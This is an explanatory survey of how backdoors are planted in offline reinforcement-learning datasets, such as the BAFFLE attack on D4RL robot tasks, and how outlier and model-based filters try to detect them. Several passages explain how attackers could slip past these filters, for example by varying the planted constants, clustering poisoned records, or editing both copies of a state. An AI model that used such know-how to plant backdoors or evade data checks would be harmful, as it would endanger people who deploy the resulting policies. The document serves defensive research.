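# Filtering Poisoned Trajectories from Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets

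## Offline datasets, backdoors and what a filter is meant to do

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, such as a robot controller, from a fixed file of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior according to the rewards it receives. In the offline version, the actions were recorded earlier, often by someone else, and the people training the program have only the recording. This saves time and avoids dangerous experiments, but it also lets anyone who can edit the recording influence what the program learns. They can even plant a backdoor, which is a learned link that makes the program behave badly when a particular pattern appears in its input and normally otherwise. Filtering is the attempt to find and delete the edited records before training.

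### Learning from a fixed file

The smallest unit in such a file is the transition, which records one step. It holds the state of the system (such as joint angles and speeds, or a camera image), the action, the reward and the next state. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of transitions from the start of one attempt at a task to its end. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted slightly. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recording, which may be a trained program, a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or a mixture of these, and the people who train on the file often do not know which.

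Offline training is useful in medicine because a hospital would not let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but it has years of treatment histories. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the states are symptoms and test results, and the actions are the treatments that physicians chose.

A policy can only improve on the recorded behavior by departing from it somewhere, so training has to estimate what would have happened under actions that nobody took. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an online algorithm that gets such an estimate wrong can try the action and observe the result. An offline algorithm cannot. Levine and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a policy copies the correct action in every recorded state and errs with probability ε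 on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε. If the trainers can also run the policy, then collect and label the states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. With a thousand steps and one error per thousand, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second allows about one mistake in the whole episode. The offline bound is larger because one mistake can take the policy into states that the dataset does not cover, where it makes more mistakes.

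The missing check also matters for security. Suppose a record shows a robot throwing itself backwards and earning a high reward. Trying the action once on the real robot would show that the reward is false, but offline training uses it in the same way as the true rewards.

Most offline algorithms compensate for the missing check by staying close to actions in the data. Many of them learn a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and then favour the actions with the highest estimates. The estimates for actions absent from the data are guesses, and picking the highest tends to select overestimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours relative to those for recorded actions, so that the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. Implicit Q-learning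 (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates unrecorded actions. It learns which recorded actions did well in each state and copies those with exponentially greater weight. Behavioural cloning (BC) ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions. These methods remain in use. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses CQL and IQL as its traditional baselines, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) extends the conservative approach from single steps to longer stretches of a trajectory.

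This conservatism gives little protection against poisoning because it penalises actions that are missing from the dataset, and a poisoned dataset already includes the attacker's bad action with a reward attached.

### The D4RL datasets

Most experiments on the subject use D4RL, a public collection of datasets and simulators that Fu, Nachum and colleagues introduced in *D4RL* (2020). Its best-known part covers three simulated walking and running bodies, called hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, and three of its dataset types recur throughout the literature:

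- **Medium.** Fu and colleagues trained a policy, stopped early and recorded one million steps of its behaviour. Descriptions of its skill vary: *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts it at about a third of expert performance, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) at about half.
- **Medium-replay.** This is everything the policy experienced while it was learning to reach the medium level, early falls included.
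- **Medium-expert.** Equal amounts of medium and expert data, two million steps in all.

Trajectory quality varies widely in medium-replay. For the hopper, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* reports 2,041 trajectories with an average return of 467 and a best return of 3,193, not far below the expert average of 3,511. (Reported sizes differ between papers. These trajectories total 402,000 steps, whereas Fu and colleagues originally listed 200,920.) A filter that treats clumsy or poorly rewarded behaviour as suspicious will flag many of these trajectories even if no attacker has tampered with the data.

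Papers usually report results on a normalised scale, where 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 that of an expert:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

### Who supplies the data

A few researchers produced D4RL by running simulators, but robot data in 2025 and 2026 comes from a much larger and less familiar group of people. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, reports that the number of robotics datasets on its site grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics its largest dataset category. Its LeRobot project supplies free software for recording and sharing robot data, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* describes an effort to make recording possible at home, at school or anywhere else. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,200 individual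 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the project's format by September 2025, and the cheapest robot arm it lists costs about €225.

Most of the datasets are small. Contributors had shared 5,161 datasets for one of these cheap arms, the SO-100, with 78,510 episodes in total, or about 15 each. For the Panda, an industrial arm common in research laboratories, 588 datasets held 926,776 episodes. Anyone who wants a large amount of data from hobbyists has to pool datasets from many strangers. An attacker also needs to poison fewer trajectories when a dataset is small. Cadene and colleagues note that one popular method gives good policies from as few as 50 real-world trajectories, and poisoning 10% of a dataset that size takes five.

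Companies also sell demonstrations, in which paid operators steer robots by remote control through the same task repeatedly. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Companies also pay for video of people. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on a startup that pays gig workers to record video and says three frontier AI labs are among its customers. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on people who film their own housework. Such footage contains no robot actions, so filters that score transitions cannot be applied to it directly. Much of the robot data is used for behavioural cloning, which needs no rewards, whereas most of the evidence on filtering comes from simulated data that includes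 them.

### Poisoning and the threat model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. A crude attack makes the policy worse everywhere, which ordinary testing would reveal. With a backdoor, the policy behaves well until a trigger appears in its observations, such as an unusual sensor reading or a small mark in a camera image. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the first study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning, gives the example of a white square covering 1% of a picture of the road.

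Their threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, is the one that matters for filtering. The attacker can edit the dataset and publish it, as any provider or maintainer can. The attacker does not choose the training algorithm or take part in training, and does not need access to the environment. The developers download the dataset, train a policy, test it under normal conditions and deploy it, and the attacker later presents the trigger to the deployed policy.

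Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because developers do not know what trigger to test with. Gong and colleagues modified 10% of the data in four tasks by pairing triggered observations with bad actions and high rewards. Without the trigger, the trained policies lost only 3.4% of their performance on average, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, about 5% of an episode, performance fell by 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% in three robot-control tasks and by 47.4% in a driving task. None of the nine offline algorithms they tried was immune. Fine-tuning the trained policies on clean data did little to remove the backdoor, which is a good reason to look for poisoned data before training.

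The 10% here is the poisoning rate, the fraction of records that the attacker has altered or added. The rate depends on whether a record is a whole trajectory or a single transition. If a dataset has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, an attacker who edits one step in each of 100 trajectories has altered 10% of the trajectories but only 0.01% of the transitions. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts trajectories when the attacker interferes during data collection, because the interference changes what happens next in the episode. It counts transitions when the attacker edits the finished dataset, since that changes only the edited rows.

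Researchers disagree about how hard such tampering is to spot. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) consider dangerous demonstrations inserted directly into cloning datasets trivial to detect by inspection. That is plausible when a person can watch a video of a robot doing something alarming. It is much less plausible for a million rows of joint angles, where nobody can tell by eye whether an odd row is an attack or a stumble. The claim also doesn't cover demonstrations that look safe, which are what the attacker in their own scenario, a malicious provider of remote-control data, delivers.

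### What a filter does

When people cannot inspect the records themselves, a program has to do it. Nearly every proposed filter works the same way. It first scores each transition or trajectory by how suspicious it looks. The score may come directly from the data, such as how far a value lies from its neighbours, or from a scoring model, which is a network that the defender trains on the suspect data only to examine its internal activations or errors. The defender then sets a threshold, removes every record that scores above it, and trains the final policy from scratch on the rest.

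The filter can miss poisoned records, which then stay in the training set, or flag clean ones, which the defender then throws away. Losing clean records can do harm even in a dataset of a million steps, because those that look most unusual may be the rare skilled ones or the only examples of recovery from a fall.

Researchers measure the two errors with precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

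Suppose a file holds 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 are poisoned. A filter flags 150, and 60 of those are poisoned. Its precision is 60/150, or 0.40, its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.48. The table compares these results with those of a looser threshold on the same scores and of the useless policy of flagging everything.

| Threshold | Flagged | Poisoned among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Poisoned left | Clean deleted |
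|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 40 | 90 |
| Loose | 300 | 80 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 | 220 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0 | 900 |

The last row is a useful baseline. At a 10% poisoning rate, a filter can reach an F1 of 0.18 simply by flagging every trajectory. Accuracy would be even more misleading, since a filter that flags nothing classifies 90% of the trajectories correctly.

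The first two rows show a weakness of F1. Loosening the threshold lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.40, yet it halves the number of poisoned trajectories that reach training. Which setting is better depends on how few poisoned trajectories the attack needs and how useful the lost clean data was, and F1 reflects neither. The defender also has to choose the threshold without knowing the poisoning rate. A researcher who planted the trigger can find out which setting is better by training on the remaining data and presenting the trigger, but a buyer can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

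## What a poisoned record changes, and whether to filter steps or episodes

A buyer who does not know the trigger can still look for traces of the editing. BAFFLE, an attack by Gong and colleagues, is a useful example because its edits are simple. Each record is a triple ⟨s, a, r⟩ of state, action and reward. BAFFLE picks records at random and replaces each with ⟨s + δ, a_w, r_h⟩, where δ is the trigger, a_w is a harmful action and r_h is a high reward.

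### What goes into each field

In the three walking tasks, the trigger consists of three velocity readings from one part of the robot. Gong and colleagues set these readings to their median values in the clean data so that the trigger doesn't stand out. In the driving task, the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of a 48 × 48 image.

The harmful action comes from a second policy, trained on the same dataset to earn as little reward as possible. Picking low-reward actions from the dataset would work less well, because most of the recorded actions came from a reasonable policy, and even the worst may be fairly sensible. The second policy is much worse. In the hopper task, it earned an average return of 252, compared with 3,559 for the best policy trained on clean data.

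The reward is the 75th percentile of the clean rewards. This is high enough to make the harmful action attractive but avoids adding many near-maximum rewards, which would look suspicious.

Except for the white patch, none of these values is unusual on its own, but their repetition is. If the attacker writes the same constants into every altered record, a tenth of the file shares exactly the same reward and, in the walking tasks, the same three velocities. Simulators record such quantities to many decimal places, so exact repeats should be rare in clean data, and counting them could expose this version of the attack. But slight random variation in the constants would defeat this check, and the backdoor tolerates variation. When Gong and colleagues added noise to the trigger at test time, the average loss of performance barely changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%.

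### How well the attack works

The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 10%, averaged over nine offline algorithms. The last two columns compare one unbroken 20-step trigger with about 20 single-step triggers spread over the episode. Robot episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and driving episodes about 200.

| Task | D4RL dataset | Records | Altered | Loss without trigger | Loss, one 20-step trigger | Loss, about 20 separate steps |
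|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-cheetah | medium | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2d | medium | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Driving | carla-lane | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Without the trigger, the hopper's loss is 9.6%, but roughly four points of that come from one unstable algorithm that lost about 35%. Gong and colleagues measure losses on a scale from the return of the best clean policy, at 0%, to that of the attacker's deliberately bad policy, at 100%.

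The trigger itself does little harm to policies trained on clean data. Showing it every 20 steps reduced their performance by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned policies.

The driving average somewhat overstates the danger. Five of the nine algorithms barely learned to drive even without a trigger, and nobody would deploy those policies. The three that drove well (behavioural cloning, CQL and IQL) lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, an average of 27%, compared with 47% for all nine. The hopper result is more reliable, since the six algorithms that learned to hop well lost between 48% and 86%.

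Gong and colleagues did not test poisoning rates below 10%, so these results do not show how few altered records would be enough. They also tried adding the altered records to the dataset instead of replacing existing records with them. The effect on normal performance was nearly the same, but the file grew, which a developer who knows the expected size could notice.

### What each edit can contradict

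The simplest way to detect an altered state is to compare it with the records on either side. Suppose the steps are 0.01 seconds apart and a joint angle moves from 0.50 to 0.53 to 0.56 radians. The joint is turning at about 3 radians per second, so a speed of 0.2 in the middle record is inconsistent with the neighbouring angles, even though 0.2 may be a common speed elsewhere in the file. The mismatch is smaller when the true speed is near the median, so some altered records will pass. In the driving data, the patch appears in one frame and is usually gone in the next.

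An altered action can contradict the recorded next state, which still results from the original action. For example, the substitute action might drive a robot's legs hard backwards while the next state shows it striding on as before. A defender can train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then look for large residuals, which are the gaps between the predicted and recorded states. But competent behaviour policies rarely take such actions, so the model has few examples from which to learn their results. Its predictions will also be poor for honest records of rare actions.

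A poisoned record's reward can contradict the task's reward rule. In half-cheetah, moving forward earns a positive reward and moving backward a negative one, so a high reward for a step that sends the robot backward is false. A buyer who has the formula can recompute every reward in the file. If the rewards came from human ratings or an undocumented sensor, the buyer has to estimate the rule from the same suspect data. Because the attacker picks records at random, the edit lowers the reward in about a quarter of them.

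Gong and colleagues tested filters based on networks' activations, which mostly failed, and did not test checks of this kind.

### Whether the file holds a second copy of the state

An edited state would be easy to find if the file stored each next state as a separate entry. If an attacker changed only the state in record 500, the next-state entry of record 499 would still hold the original reading, and one line of code would find the mismatch.

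BAFFLE's records have no next-state entry. Gong and colleagues used the algorithms in d3rlpy, an open-source library for offline reinforcement learning. d3rlpy's *MDPDataset* builds a dataset from observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode markers. The example code in d3rlpy's *Replay Buffer* fills in the next state by reading the observation in the following row. Editing a state therefore also changes the previous record's next state, so the two always agree.

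This arrangement also means that one altered row can corrupt two transitions. A transition is clean only if its own row and the following row are both untouched. If an attacker alters 10% of rows at random, 81% of transitions (0.9 × 0.9) are clean and 19% contain at least one edited value. Deleting the altered rows doesn't repair the file, because the software would then join the rows on either side of each gap and treat two steps of movement as one. The defender has to split the episode at each gap or also discard the transition just before it.

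Some versions of the same data do contain a second copy. Rofunc (2023), a robot-learning package, reads a separate next-observation field from version 2 of the D4RL files for all three walking robots. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists the simulator's positions and velocities beside the observations in versions 1 and 2 of the hopper data, but not in version 0. An attacker who overwrites three velocities in the observations but leaves the simulator's velocities unchanged leaves the original values in the file. A mismatch isn't proof of an attack, because version 2 fixed errors in these same fields, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains D4RL.

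Robot demonstrations vary in the same way. robomimic, a toolkit for learning from them, has a separate group for next observations. *Dataset Standards*, the format guide for Minari (D4RL's successor), shows how dataset creators can add the simulator's full state to each record when the observations omit it.

These comparisons take almost no compute, so a buyer should always run them, but must first check where the second copy came from. D4RL has a loading function that derives next observations from the stored rows, and comparing them with those same rows can't reveal tampering. A careful attacker will also edit both copies to match, and the buyer can then detect the edits only if they contradict the physics or the reward rule.

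### When the edits are scattered

A filter can judge single steps or whole episodes, and the better choice depends on how the attacker spread the edits. Deleting whole episodes seems the cautious option, since an episode with one false record may have others. Against scattered edits, it destroys the dataset. If each step has a 10% chance of alteration, a 1,000-step episode escapes untouched with probability

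0.9^1000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶

The average such episode contains 100 altered steps. Real hopper episodes are shorter because the robot falls over. TensorFlow's catalogue counts 3,214 episodes in version 2 of the medium-expert data, or about 620 steps each, but an episode of that length still has only about a 4 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of containing no altered steps. Only episodes that ended almost at once have a reasonable chance, which is 12% at 20 steps. A defender who deleted every episode with an altered step would be left with a small number of episodes in which the robot fell almost immediately.

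Deleting every episode that contains a poisoned step discards most of the data unless the poisoning rate is very low. If episodes are 1,000 steps long, the share with no altered steps is about 0.004% when the attacker alters 1% of steps, 37% at 0.1% and 90% at 0.01%.

Scattered edits call for a filter that deletes individual steps, but a single step may provide very little evidence of tampering. Suppose a filter's suspicion scores for clean steps are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for altered steps follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.3. A threshold that flags 5% of clean steps would then flag only about 9% of altered steps.

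Summing the scores over each episode does not help much here. Altering 100 of 1,000 steps raises the episode's total by 30, which is just under one standard deviation of the clean totals (√1000, or about 32). Every long episode in the file has also shifted by about the same amount, so there are no clean long episodes left for comparison. The defender would need trusted data from elsewhere to detect the shift.

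### When the edits are concentrated

An attacker could put the same number of altered steps into a tenth of the episodes and leave the rest alone. Weak evidence then adds up. Take 100 altered steps in a row, each with the 0.3 shift from the example above. If their scores are independent, the mean of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. The shift in the mean is still 0.3, which is now three standard deviations. In general, a shift of d per step becomes

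shift of the scaled mean = d × √n

for n altered steps. With the threshold again set to flag 5% of clean cases, the filter now catches 91% of the altered stretches, compared with 9% of single steps.

It is not entirely clear whether BAFFLE poisons scattered steps or whole episodes. Gong and colleagues' description of the method says that they replace individual experiences at random, which scatters the edits. But in their printed reply to reviewers, who had criticised the selection as arbitrary, they say that they sample episodes at random, and defend this as a way to avoid detectable patterns. Later attackers need not choose at random. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets critical samples, because earlier attacks struggled against conservative algorithms such as CQL. Someone buying a dataset therefore can't assume that poisoned steps will be scattered or that they will be grouped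 into episodes.

Interference during data collection produces concentrated edits more naturally. In the trajectory-level attack that Liu and colleagues define, the attacker sees everything that has happened so far and can alter any number of steps in an episode. If the robot actually carries out the harmful action, the next state is its true consequence, so the two no longer contradict each other. The defender then has to rely on the reward, the trigger or the unusual course of the whole episode.

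### Where the addition of evidence fails

The factor of √n applies when the scores of different steps are independent, which they are not in recorded movement. A robot's posture barely changes in a hundredth of a second, so if one step looks odd, the next probably does too. Suppose the correlation between clean scores is 0.9 for neighbouring steps, 0.81 for steps two apart, 0.73 for steps three apart, and so on. A hundred steps then carry about as much information as six independent ones, and the shift falls from 3 standard deviations to about 0.7.

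Longer stretches help with correlation that fades, but an episode also has features that last from beginning to end, such as an unskilled policy, a worn joint or an operator with an unusual style. If these give every pair of steps in an episode a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the mean score over n steps is

(1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) / n

which never falls below 0.1. For 100 steps, the shift is 0.9 standard deviations, and no episode is long enough to bring it to 1. A filter that assumed independence would report many clumsy but honest episodes as extreme outliers. To avoid this, a defender can estimate the spread from the scores of whole episodes instead of dividing by √n, although that reveals the lack of evidence without supplying any more.

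Scattered edits have one weakness, which is that a filter can compare a step with others in the same episode, most of which are clean. Features that affect the whole episode largely cancel out in this comparison. Concentrated edits that fill an episode leave no clean steps to compare against.

A sensible filter for an unknown attacker therefore scores single steps first, then pools the scores over windows of several lengths. If 100 altered steps form one block in a 1,000-step episode and step scores are independent, averaging over the whole episode gives a shift of only 0.95 standard deviations, while averaging over a window that fits the block gives 3. But the episode contains 901 overlapping windows of 100 steps, and some clean ones will score highly by chance, so the defender has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms.

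Whether to filter steps or episodes also depends on the training algorithm. CQL, IQL and behavioural cloning can learn from separate transitions, so they can still use a dataset with steps removed. Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer learn from longer stretches and label each step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. d3rlpy computes this label from the recorded rewards up to the end of the episode. One false reward at step 900 therefore changes the labels of all the steps before it, even those the attacker never touched, and a defender who removes the false record has to correct those labels too.

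## Outlier scores computed from the data

An outlier score measures how much a record differs from the rest of the file. The simplest scores use one value at a time. Others model how states, actions and rewards relate, which exposes edits that the simple scores miss. However, a buyer with no other data has to fit the model to the suspect file, and the model may then learn the poisoned records as normal.

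### Range checks and Mahalanobis distance

A range check treats each feature separately:

score = |x − median| / spread

The spread can be the standard deviation or a measure less sensitive to extreme values. This check finds broken sensors and absurd rewards. It misses BAFFLE's trigger in the walking tasks because the attack sets three velocities to their medians, which score 0.

Range checks also produce many false alarms when a state has many features. The hopper's state has 11. If they were independent and normally distributed, only 0.27% of clean values would fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, but flagging every record with at least one such value would flag 2.9% of clean records.

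Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. If μ is the mean of the records and Σ their covariance matrix, the score of a record x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when features nearly duplicate each other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) applies this form to states, state-action pairs or whole transitions.

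Suppose two joint speeds have a correlation of 0.9, and we measure each in standard deviations from its mean. A record with speeds of 1 and 1 has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of about 1, while a record with speeds of 1 and −1 has a D² of 20. A value at least that large would occur about once in 22,000 normally distributed records. A range check would score the two records the same.

The formula assumes that clean data forms a single ellipse around the mean. Walking data looks more like a loop, since the legs repeat a cycle of postures. The average posture may lie in the middle of the loop, where there are no clean records, yet its D² is 0.

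A large group of poisoned records can also hide itself. Suppose a fraction ε of the file shares one set of values, however extreme. The group pulls the mean towards itself and stretches the covariance in its own direction, so its D² can never exceed

(1 − ε) / ε

At a 10% poisoning rate the limit is 9. The average D² over any file is about equal to the number of features, so in an 11-feature file this group would score lower than the average record. At 1% the limit rises to 99, and the group could stand out. Defenders can reduce the problem by estimating μ and Σ from only the most tightly grouped part of the file, but this also makes rare legitimate behaviour look more extreme.

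### Isolation forests

An isolation forest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It takes a small random sample of records, splits it at a random value of a random feature, and keeps splitting until every record is alone. Unusual records tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The forest repeats this with many samples and computes

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the record and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 records, c is about 10.2. A record that needs four splits scores 0.76, and one that needs the expected number scores 0.5.

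Groups of similar poisoned records weaken this score too. A sample of 256 contains about 26 poisoned records at a 10% poisoning rate, compared with two or three at 1%. One split may separate all 26 from the clean data, but the tree then needs several more to separate them from each other, so each looks fairly normal.

An isolation forest can also score summaries of several steps. Mittag and colleagues describe DEXTER, a 2024 detector that extracts time-series features from the observations and applies an ensemble of isolation forests to them.

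### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If f is the compressing half and g the rebuilding half, the score is

score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The network learns to reconstruct common patterns well, including curved ones such as the loop of a walking cycle. It makes larger errors on records that don't fit those patterns, so those records get high outlier scores.

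In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) tested this on 10,000 recorded steps of a simulated robot arm picking up an object. They added random noise to 20% of the states and, independently, to 20% of the actions. For each filter, they used the same procedure to repair the flagged values where possible, then trained a policy on the result.

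| Filter | Success rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| None, and no repair | 45.4% |
| Random labels | 51.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 76.8% |
| Reconstruction error | 86.0% |
| Both combined | 91.8% |

The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid discarding rare but essential steps. The arm spends most of its time moving and only a few steps closing its gripper, so an autoencoder may reconstruct the grasp badly and flag it. If the grasping records form a small but dense group, the local outlier factor passes them, but it would also pass a dense group of near-identical poisoned records.

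The success rate depended heavily on the threshold. Chen and colleagues normally trusted the half of the values with the lowest scores, which gave a 90.5% success rate. Trusting 90% let in too much noise, and success fell to 53.8%. Trusting only 40% reduced it to 32.6%, and trusting 30% reduced it to 3%. A defender who keeps tightening the threshold to be safe could easily end up with a robot that almost always fails.

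This noise was random, whereas an attacker can choose edits that are small and harmful. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) changed states and actions by at most about 5% of their size to remove rare behaviour from the data. The attack used no trigger, and altering 1% of the data reduced average performance by 83%. They also tested GradCon, an anomaly detector built on an autoencoder, at a 5% poisoning rate. Its average F1 was 12.5% for poisoned data and 12.0% for clean data. Flagging every record would have given 9.5%, so the detector was nearly useless.

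### ADG's detector

An autoencoder trained on a corrupted file can learn to reproduce the corruption, and then the corrupted records no longer score highly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, tackle this problem with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise. Training takes a record x₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise ε at one of 100 levels:

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

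As the noise level k rises, ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and x_k becomes almost pure noise. The network receives x_k and predicts ε. At low noise levels, x_k is almost identical to the original record, so the network can memorise corrupted records and fit their values as if they were correct.

The detector works as follows:

1. For each step in the file, take a window of 11 steps, with five on either side of the step in question. The window contains either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards.
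2. Train the network only at levels 30 to 100, where the added noise hides most of the difference between clean and corrupted records. Its target is the window with level-30 noise already added, so it never learns to reproduce the raw values.
3. Give the trained network the window without added noise, scaled as it would be at level 30. The score is the squared size of the noise that the network predicts for the central step. It should predict almost none for a clean step.
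4. Rescale all the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and flag every step above 0.20.

The choice of level 30 is a compromise. Suppose the corruption adds variance ι² to a feature that normally has variance 1. After the model adds its own noise, the spread around a corrupted record's clean value exceeds the spread around a clean record by the factor

1 + ι² ᾱ_k / (1 − ᾱ_k)

For random errors of up to one standard deviation in either direction, ι² is 1/3. The factor is then 1.33 when ᾱ_k is 0.5 and 1.04 when it is 0.1. At high noise levels, clean and corrupted records are nearly indistinguishable to the network, which prevents it from memorising the corruption. But the gap between their scores also shrinks as noise increases, so the detector scores records at the lowest noise level it trained on, where the gap is largest.

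If the last step rescales by the largest score in the file, one absurd record can push all the other scores below 0.20. It is better to remove such records with a range check first.

In the main experiments, Liu, Yang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the records at a scale of 1.0, which moved states and actions by up to one standard deviation in each feature. Some of the corruption was random. For the rest, they followed the gradient of a value function trained on clean data to find the changes within that limit that lowered the estimated value most. They corrupted either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. The random false rewards lay anywhere between −30 and 30. Rewards in the hopper medium-replay data average about 2.4 per step, so a range check alone would catch most of the false ones.

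Liu, Yang and colleagues measured false negatives, the corrupted records that the detector missed, on data from a kitchen robot and a robotic hand with randomly corrupted states. With ordinary training, the diffusion model detected some of the corruption at first, then quickly overfitted to the corrupted records. Training only at high noise levels worked much better, and the detector missed fewer corrupted records when those levels started at 30 than at 15 or 50. They conclude that nearly all the records the detector passed were clean. In a separate walker2d test, detection improved substantially as the window grew from one step to seven, and changed little beyond that.

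Training the detector on the walker2d data took about 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.9 hours for training a policy with IQL. ADG then repairs the flagged records instead of deleting them.

All of these tests used added noise or altered values, with no trigger tied to a chosen action. Randomly corrupted records share no pattern for the network to learn. A backdoored dataset repeatedly pairs the same trigger with similar actions, and training at high noise levels does not stop a network from learning a pattern shared by a tenth of the data. The window might still reveal BAFFLE's sudden jump to median velocities, since the robot would be moving differently in the neighbouring steps, but ADG's experiments did not test this.

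### Residuals of dynamics and reward models

ADG's windows capture which sequences are common. A dynamics model f predicts what a particular action does, so it can expose a step whose state, action and next state are all ordinary but don't belong together. A reward model g does the same for rewards. Their residuals are

dynamics residual = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

reward residual = |r − g(s, a, s′)|

where s′ is the recorded next state. These checks look promising against BAFFLE because its altered actions and rewards can contradict the recorded movement. There appears to be no published test of either residual against a backdoor in offline reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible sequences as a direction for future defences, which is a similar idea.

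Randomness in the environment can produce large residuals even in unpoisoned data, such as when a robot slips. If a filter deletes every such record, the policy will be trained on data in which the robot never slips. In *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies performed poorly in the real environment when they were trained with a model that ignored this variation and predicted only the expected next state. Adding the residuals back to the predictions produced policies that achieved higher rewards, with either 500 or 1,000 recorded trajectories.

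A defender can allow for randomness by predicting a range of outcomes. Mittag and colleagues use a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which trains several networks and draws several possible next states from each. Its score is the smallest squared distance between any of these predictions and the recorded next state:

score = min over all predictions ŝ′ of ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

An honest slip scores low if at least one prediction includes a similar slip.

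Poorly trained models also cause false alarms. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) studies an algorithm that uses a dynamics model to judge actions outside the dataset. The policy was consistently worse when the dynamics model had been trained for only 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of the full 100,000. On half-cheetah's medium-replay data, the algorithm could then perform worse than a version with no dynamics model. A filter based on an inaccurate model would likely delete good records because the model hadn't learned to predict them.

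Reward residuals are a much weaker signal of poisoning when the defender has to estimate the reward rule. Human raters, for example, may disagree about identical steps or respond to something the recorded state leaves out. If honest rewards scatter around the fitted rule with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds 0.5, a threshold that flags 5% of clean records would catch only about 8% of the altered ones.

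The most serious difficulty is that f and g can learn the false pattern in the poisoned records. Suppose 100,000 records pair the trigger with a harmful action, an unchanged forward stride and a high reward. A flexible model may learn that this action works well when the trigger is present, and the residuals of the poisoned records will shrink. Training on half of the episodes and scoring the other half does not solve this, because both halves contain the same pattern. A simpler model might fail to learn the pattern, which would leave the poisoned records with large residuals, but it would also fit unusual clean steps badly. Fitting the models to trusted data avoids the problem if the buyer has enough of it.

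### How the scores compare on trajectories

*OOD-RL-Bench* provides a common test for trajectory detectors. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated it on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with an eight-number state and four possible actions. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean trajectories, then introduced nine kinds of fault one at a time, with 20 trajectories for each. Every fault started at step 166, in episodes of up to 500 steps. They edited the recorded observations for five of the faults and interfered with the running simulation for the other four.

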